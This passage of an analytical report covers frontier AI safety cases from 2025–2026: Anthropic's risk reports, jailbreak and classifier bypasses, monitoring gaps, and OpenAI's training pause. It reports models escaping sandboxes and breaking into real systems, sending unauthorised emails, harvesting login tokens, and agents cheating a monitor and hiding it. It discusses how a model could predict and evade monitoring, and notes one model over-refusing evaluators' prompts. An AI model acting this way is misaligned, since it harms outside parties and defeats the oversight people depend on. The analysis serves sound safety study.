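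The estimate of 0.06 depends on attackers having to spend extra time on every answer. A universal jailbreak removes most of that extra time, because the attacker does the hard work once and can then ask freely. Six hours of work spread over four months adds little delay. If somebody posts the method online, every novice can use it, and the extra risk goes back up to about 0.26 a year for as long as the method works.

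Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly. In their example, novices still have to do months of work after the safeguards fail, so the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month stays within the limit.

Anthropic's experience gives this approach partial support. The company had expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none that had become public since May 2025. But the company took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately. Anthropic also assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, and says it is less confident in its safeguards if a short conversation is enough.

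Some of the method's other assumptions will get harder to defend as models improve. It treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a more capable assistant might encourage more people to try. It also assumes that attackers gain little from making more requests per day, which may be false if an AI agent can do much of the work itself. Most of the inputs are also expert guesses. If the number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the final risk estimate. The proportion of risk that the safeguards remove is more dependable, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out.

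The method works worst for harms that happen quickly, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the UK institute's hardest simulated network in less than a day, so an attacker with a working jailbreak might finish long before the developer notices. A one-month limit on repairs provides almost no protection against such attacks.

### Whether training can make models reliable

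Classifiers mainly guard against people who want to cause harm. To prevent a model from acting harmfully on its own, developers also depend on training. Suppose further training reduced the share of test scenarios in which a model tried to break out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain its actions, from 40% to 4%.

That would be a large improvement, but the model would still try in one scenario in 25, so the developer couldn't rely on its good behaviour in place of a secure sandbox. Even a perfect test record wouldn't remove the need for a sandbox. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

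AI may help developers fix such problems faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying jailbreaks. Teams of five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the results to choose the next. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

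Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

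An experiment on a much larger model is more directly relevant to frontier safety cases. Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this result holds up, developers could repair known problems quickly in each new model, which would help them keep a safety case up to date.

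But the agents could only work on failures that somebody had already found a way to measure, so faster repairs don't help with hazards that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Models are less good at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the leaders on general tests of agentic work.

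The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model, so it can't rank the models reliably. Human researchers also agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and before the organisers removed less confident judgements. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, these results don't suggest that developers can leave it to models to decide which safety problems matter.

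Using AI to write training data also creates a new risk. In ten of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught, an agent copied a test's format when making training data and tried to hide this from the monitor. A misaligned model might similarly write data that passes a safety screen but makes the next model misaligned. So a developer can't show that a model is safe just by screening its training data, and also has to test the trained model.

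### When the weights are public

Classifiers and account checks no longer protect a model once its developer publishes the weights. Refusal training is part of the model, but anyone with a copy can reverse it with further training, and nobody else will see the attempts. If testers later discover a serious problem, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies people already have.

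Some open models also start with weaker protections. According to 4o4-ai's summary of a safety study, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused significantly fewer requests related to mass-casualty weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. The researchers removed text related to biological threats and trained the models from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Filtering did over ten times better on this test than earlier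 methods that altered a model after its main training.

Data filtering is the most promising safeguard for public weights because it restores part of the inability argument. However, filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related science. Anthropic removed some dangerous data when training its models, but says that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect. Filtering is also a poor fit for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge to find flaws.

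### How much access each type of harm allows

The argument that safeguards can support public access to a hosted model is strongest for the threat from novices seeking help with known biological weapons. Novices probably need many answers over a long period, which gives the developer time to notice and fix a jailbreak. Blocking their requests also affects few other users. For the argument to hold, the developer has to keep testers working continuously and fix jailbreaks faster than Anthropic had managed by early 2026. Even then, the evidence supports the claim that safeguards greatly reduce the added risk, but not that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in ten million a year.

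Experts trying to develop new weapons are harder to stop because they need less help, can recognise wrong answers and ask questions that resemble legitimate research. By February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all uses of this kind, and it doubted whether it could make the risk very low without hindering beneficial science so much that the safeguards did more harm than good. For a model that could substantially help these experts, the better-supported option is to restrict its advanced biology abilities to vetted researchers.

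In cybersecurity, attacks can be fast, legitimate users need many of the same abilities as attackers, and the UK institute keeps finding jailbreaks that leave those abilities intact. The results support giving the full abilities of the strongest models to vetted users such as the 150 security teams, with logging and agreed targets. A developer can still offer the public a version that blocks the most dangerous requests, but it has to assume that some skilled attackers will get past the block and give evidence in its safety case that the damage they could do is tolerable.

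The harm a model can cause on its own depends mostly on its permissions. Developers can give many people access to a model that acts only inside a secure sandbox, even if the model occasionally tries to break the rules. The experiments on training don't support giving the same model unsupervised access to important systems, even if few people use it.

A safety case for public weights must hold even after every removable safeguard is gone. For the strongest models, the cyber results rule out a case based on the model's inability to cause harm. Data filtering has so far shown good results only in biology and on small models.

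## What developers' written risk arguments show

A written risk argument shows which claims a developer will defend, and for which models, uses and harms. Anthropic published at least five such arguments between October 2025 and August 2026, so readers can see how they changed as its models improved.

### Anthropic's reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's policy might impose later. It concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, as well as its first full Risk Report, which also covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos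 Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It published its second Risk Report in August.

| Report | Models | Harms | Uses | Date | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage led by the model | Internal and external, with most attention to Anthropic and major governments | Evidence to 20 August 2025 | Very low but not negligible |
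| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage led by the model | Mainly use inside powerful organisations | Versions of February and March 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| February Risk Report | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Internal and external | February 2026, next report due in three to six months | Very low for misalignment |
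| August Risk Report | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | The same three | Internal and external | Evidence to 15 July 2026 | Low for all three |

Anthropic (2025) based the pilot on three claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. In one test of concealment, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task.

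These limits protect well against long, complicated plots, because an unreliable model would probably fail visibly in some of its attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that they protect less well against harm from a single action. It also lacked high confidence that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability to deceive, and it expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

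Anthropic stopped gathering most of the evidence for its pilot risk report on 20 August 2025 and published the report on 28 October. It judged that the argument also held for Claude Opus 4.1, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so some of Anthropic's newest models were already outside the report's scope when it was published.

An internal team and METR reviewed the pilot. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the pilot's authors, the reviewers disputed some details but accepted the conclusion. METR saw an unredacted version and could question staff across the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was also fairly favourable to the report on Opus 4.6, finding the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. Not all of that evidence was reassuring, as NDTV reported that Opus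 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task and had aggressively collected login tokens during internal use.

### The August argument on misalignment

By August the argument had become much more elaborate. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, copying itself out of the company's control, or influencing decisions in a major government. It separates misalignment it has reason to believe exists from misalignment it doesn't know about. It calls unknown misalignment "pervasive" if it would appear in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss.

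For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors: the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic gives eight claims to support its conclusion that the total risk is low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz responded to each claim.

| Anthropic's claim | Main grounds | Mowshowitz's response |
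|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are poor at hidden reasoning and at disguising actions | Probably true for now, but a model with such capabilities could distort the tests |
| 2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm | Observed misbehaviour mostly served the task at hand | Reasonable if only active catastrophes count |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests | Agrees, but finds some of the arguments weak |
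| 4. Unknown, context-dependent misalignment causes little expected harm | Similar evidence, held with less confidence | Probably true, but weakly argued |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the types in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and monitoring would catch one | Sceptical, especially about a model copying itself out |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the type in claim 3 | Partly claim 1 | Disagrees |
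| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic examined each of the eight pathways | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting it undetected is hard, and few people would want to | Would guess so, with doubts |

Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. The absence of alarming behaviour is good evidence that models are not seriously misaligned if they can't hide what they are doing, but much weaker evidence if they can.

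Suppose, for illustration, that if claim 1 is true, there is a 2% chance of severe pervasive misalignment, a 10% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe without safeguards, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.06%. If claim 1 is false, the tests are less informative and the monitoring is easier to evade, so the chance of misalignment might be 10% and the chance of the safeguards failing 90%. With the chance of catastrophe without safeguards still at 10%, the risk becomes 0.9%, fifteen times higher. Someone who is 90% sure of claim 1 should put the overall risk at about 0.14%, most of which comes from the 10% chance that claim 1 is false. Multiplying three small probabilities therefore understates the risk if one mistake could make two of them larger at once.

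Mowshowitz's objection to claim 6 is based on the same dependence. He argues that if a model is misaligned across a wide range of situations and Anthropic still doesn't know, Anthropic's tests and monitoring have already failed, so it shouldn't expect the same kinds of measures to prevent the harm. Anthropic, though, claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely".

### Whether monitoring would catch a model

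Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a model attempting most kinds of sabotage would need to try many times, that monitors could see many of the attempts, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring checks a quarter of attempts and detects half of those it checks. Each attempt then has a 12.5% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one of twenty independent attempts is 93%. But a single attempt would go undetected 87.5% of the time, so Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible actions, such as a model copying itself outside the company.

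The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell which attempts the monitors will check. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic admitting that its monitoring leaves out some internal use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict. One monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which common coding agents might take an impactful action, while others sample much smaller shares of other traffic. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. A METR staff member who looked for weaknesses found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

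Monitoring also depends heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. In the pilot, Anthropic admitted that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful thoughts in this reasoning, and said it was moving away from such pressure in newer models. By August it had found that the reasoning had accidentally influenced models' scores in some of their training. It put the share of affected training episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and believes the problem made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. Anthropic had previously thought it had removed almost all instances of this problem, but later found more.

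Anthropic's record of noticing misbehaviour is mixed. It had to search old transcripts in July to find three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The wider scan is good evidence that there weren't many more hidden incidents, but it doesn't show that staff would notice the next one in time to stop it.

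### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents and its greater uncertainty, but said the arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz considers "very low" misleading and points out that Anthropic rates engineered misalignment alone as "low" in claim 8. If Anthropic uses "low" in the same sense throughout, its rating for all misalignment can't be lower than its rating for engineered misalignment.

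When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's incident that month, which it did in October. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in general releases, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But the August report is weaker because Anthropic had to judge the harm from known misalignment before studying some of the most relevant evidence.

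Mowshowitz also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" are strictly defined. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a probability. Readers therefore can't tell whether a move from one label to the next means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Anthropic gives figures for one threat, a well-resourced group developing a new kind of biological weapon. As Mowshowitz reports them, each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of trying and a 1–10% chance of succeeding. If one succeeds, there is a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody uses the weapon or accidentally releases it. For ten potential attackers, multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of estimates that Mowshowitz describes. Even the lower end, converted to a risk per year, is about fifty times the yearly objective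 of 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues' example, and the event is far worse. Anthropic's models would account for only part of that risk, but the comparison shows roughly how far a "low" risk can be from the standards that safety engineers discuss.

### What the threat list leaves out

Anthropic doesn't treat cyber misuse as a core threat in the August report. Mowshowitz thinks this is because cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but that a risk report should cover them anyway. Anthropic does put cyber safeguards on its public models, but skilled attackers keep finding ways past them. Cybersecurity is also where a developer can least rely on the argument that its models aren't capable enough to cause serious harm. Leaving it out therefore removes one of the hardest parts of a case for public access.

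The misalignment section also excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz objects that a model pursuing an ordinary goal can do serious damage without intending to. In a mild example that Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions caused it to start further agents without monitoring or permission checks. One of them deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident, which is how staff found out.

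Mowshowitz's main criticism of claim 7 relies on an idea from machine learning. Engineers judge a model on examples kept out of its training, because good results on familiar examples don't show how it will handle new ones. Anthropic has thought about its eight pathways and built defences against them, so its success on those eight is weak evidence that it could stop a ninth. This is a strong objection, and a longer list wouldn't fully answer it. Anthropic could get better evidence by asking outsiders to devise new pathways and then testing whether the existing defences stop them.

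Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic relies too heavily on tests, given that models can recognise them. The trigger for "context-dependent" misalignment might simply be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models may have stronger covert capabilities than its tests reveal. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic makes such concessions without changing its conclusions.

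Outside reviewers could check only some of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the report but had no access to the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but made no redactions.

### Automated research

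METR's three reports on automated research show how much the depth of a review matters. The danger is that AI takes over the work of AI researchers and progress becomes too fast to control. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to account for planned changes to the text, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but the argument failed by the standard of a safety case, which requires the developer to convince the reviewer.

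In August, Anthropic still argued mainly from inability, saying that its models could not fully replace its research staff. In one of its tests, models look for the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, against the 85% that Anthropic thinks a full replacement would reach. Both fall short, but Model 2 alone closed over a third of the gap that Mythos 5 had left. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests were no longer informative because models did too well on them. Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before.

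Anthropic's policy also sets an early-warning threshold, which a model reaches when AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. The public report said that AI had sped up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the margin sound more meaningful than it was.

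In November, after receiving the private version and extensive internal data, METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review is good evidence for Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it also gives outsiders good reason to distrust a developer's statement that it is just below a limit.

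The review came out 113 days after the report's coverage date. At the pace METR had measured, models' time horizons could have roughly doubled by then. A review that late can improve the next report, but it can do little to inform a decision about the current models.

### A gap in the biological safeguards

Anthropic's safeguard argument for biological weapons depends on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. In August it disclosed that some traffic had bypassed them for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the lapse from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, to April 2026. The traffic came from about 50,000 people working for vendors that supply human feedback on the models. Their requests carried an "internal use" label, so the classifiers didn't run.

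The 133 million exchanges come to about 2,700 per person, or 400,000 a day across all of them, which is four times the traffic of the smaller deployment in the earlier example. These people were contractors, whom a vendor could presumably identify, so they were probably less dangerous than the same number of anonymous users. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the greatest concern is that there may be other gaps of the same kind.

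The lapse covered the whole period in which Anthropic prepared and published its February Risk Report. Anthropic has since changed its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". The classifiers may have worked as well as the company claimed, but they covered less of the traffic than it believed.

A bounty programme would probably miss this kind of gap, because its participants try to get past the classifiers rather than find traffic that never reaches them. Anthropic could look for such gaps by regularly sending forbidden test requests through every route into its models and checking that the classifiers block them. This would be an easy way to test a premise in Clymer and colleagues' example, that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

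A few contractors also exposed a smaller gap by obtaining a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models at about the same time.

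A detailed account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three areas that the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools check the training data, and agents look for flawed tasks that would reward a model for cheating. Staff also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** The developer secures both the sandbox and the research systems around it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what agents do.
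- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run stops automatically.

A member of another team then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case goes to several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies and auditors should have enough access to check the case. The developer should have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, including writing data or grading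 other models.

These rules would address several of the criticisms that assurance engineers have made. Safety work would begin before deployment, someone would be assigned to argue against the case, and new evidence could stop a run. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias would matter less if the dissenter were free to be blunt. But the dissenter and the executives with vetoes would still work for OpenAI. Judging those executives on safety in their performance reviews might help, but they would also be under pressure to finish the model.

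OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. When OpenAI published its guidelines on what a safety case should contain, it was still putting them into practice. Because the guidelines concern training, which involves no public users, a developer could satisfy all of them and still have no argument that the finished model is safe to offer to the public.

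*Managing frontier AI risk*, a follow-up OpenAI published on 18 November, extends the discussion from sandboxes during research to monitoring of internal use and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. It covers the whole life of a model in a single account, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. A description of safeguards still needs an argument that they are sufficient.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

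In its scheming safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the abilities that scheming would require. That argument could in principle support very wide access, but outside reviewers found some of its boundaries unclear, so readers can't be sure how broad the claim is. DeepMind will also need a different argument once a model gains those abilities.

Google also took part in an outside assessment with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start running without authorisation. METR made the assessment, so it is not a safety case by any of the four companies. But it shows that an outsider can ask several competitors the same question about the same period, which makes their answers easier to compare than reports each company designs itself.

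### Broader in coverage, weaker in support

Anthropic's reports have become broader in some respects. The pilot dealt with sabotage by two models, while the August report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk and more capable models, including one that Anthropic has no plans to release. The reports have also grown from about 70 pages to 186. Much of the added material is useful, since it describes failures that the company didn't have to disclose.

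The list of dangers has narrowed in places. The pilot listed nine pathways to sabotage. The August list has eight and leaves out the one Anthropic had said it was least able to rule out, in which the model leaks company secrets to harm its developer. There is a reasonable case for dropping it, because Anthropic also considered it the furthest from direct catastrophe, but a shorter list makes claim 7 harder to defend. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

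The claims supporting the conclusions have changed more than the scope. In 2025, Anthropic's first claim was that its model couldn't reliably do complex work lasting more than tens of minutes. The eight claims in August don't include this one, and public models can now handle far longer tasks. The main remaining claim about what models can't do is that they can't hide what they are doing, which is much harder to test. Anthropic has also raised its rating of misalignment risk, so it now defends a weaker conclusion with a more complicated argument.

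None of these documents makes a complete case for giving the public open-ended access to one of the strongest models. Anthropic comes closest, but its August report does not count cyber misuse as a core threat. Its argument about the harms it does cover depends on monitoring and filters that Anthropic says had gaps it took months to find.

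## What releases and incidents show

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly changed who could use their strongest models, sometimes within days, and gave safety reasons for most of the changes. Both companies also disclosed that their models had harmed outsiders during testing.

### Mythos and Fable

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of software flaws. It would not offer the model to the public because hackers could also use it to find flaws. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), the company gave the first version to about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer infrastructure, and it announced 150 more in June. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had access by 9 June, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model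 to public* (2026). These organisations are a real-life counterpart to the 150 security teams in the earlier example.

The right scope was unclear from the evidence available in April. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI began sharing a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with hundreds of organisations and said that thousands more would follow within weeks. Some security experts approved of Anthropic's caution, while others wanted more researchers to have the model so that they could learn its limits and use it for defence.

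Anthropic changed access to its Mythos-class models four more times by 1 July.

| Date (2026) | Who had access | Reason | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | About 40 organisations | The public could use the model for hacking | Mythos had found thousands of flaws |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) | Safeguards made Fable 5 hard to misuse | New safeguards |
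| 12 June | No outside users | US export controls | Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 26 June | Some US organisations (Mythos 5) | Government approval | Two weeks of work with the government on the bypass |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) | The government had lifted the controls | A new classifier and further tests |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and passes most of them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. So Anthropic opened access in June because it had replaced an argument about who the users were with one about safeguards, not because it had found the model less dangerous than it feared. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

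According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A bypass that gets only into the margin gives an attacker little. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that the larger margin would block more legitimate work.

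The Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin.

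If that is right, the government had shut down a model over help that anyone could get elsewhere. This is the right comparison, since a safety case concerns the harm that a release adds. But Anthropic ran it and had an obvious interest in the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the Center's researchers found both extremely strong.

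### One blocked technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker could keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through and the attempts were independent, 69 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and account bans could stop most people well before the 69th attempt.

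The larger limitation is that the figure covers a single technique, which Anthropic had built the classifier to stop. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop a technique Anthropic hadn't seen. OpenAI's testing of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is more informative about unseen techniques, because half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. On 30 June it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though expert testers were still looking.

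The repair also has a drawback for users, since the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Even before the withdrawal, several independent organisations had been unable to evaluate Fable 5 fully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and that it sent every prompt in one programming benchmark to Opus 4.8. It adds that some evaluators withheld their private test questions because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. Anthropic had widened public access partly by restricting what people could do with the model, and this made the product harder for outsiders to check.

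### Limits a developer can enforce

The export controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, a broader restriction than the government had asked for.

Vetted access is easier to defend than public access, and for Mythos 5 it was also easier to restore. The model's users were organisations that Anthropic and the government could identify, and the government approved a group of them on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

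A safety case for a public model could prepare for this by listing the narrower scopes that the developer can enforce at short notice, such as verified organisations only, no code execution, or no cybersecurity requests. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. If developers and governments agreed on such a scale, a safety case could state in advance which score would lead to which restriction. They had no agreed scale in June, when a bypass that Anthropic considers minor led to the broadest possible restriction.

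### OpenAI's pause

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect relied on a mistaken inability argument to decide what to monitor.

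OpenAI was also testing a stronger model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

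During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

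OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored (the computing a model uses when it runs). Anthropic's least compute-intensive misuse classifier would add less than 1%, but it checks conversations, while OpenAI's system has to follow long sequences of actions. A company that runs agents on a large scale will notice an extra 20% and will be tempted to exempt work that looks harmless. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs with tools unmonitored.

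### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra's abilities had become more worrying during August, but OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had given up its inability argument but continued to widen access, citing its safeguards as the justification.

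The release came with several restrictions:

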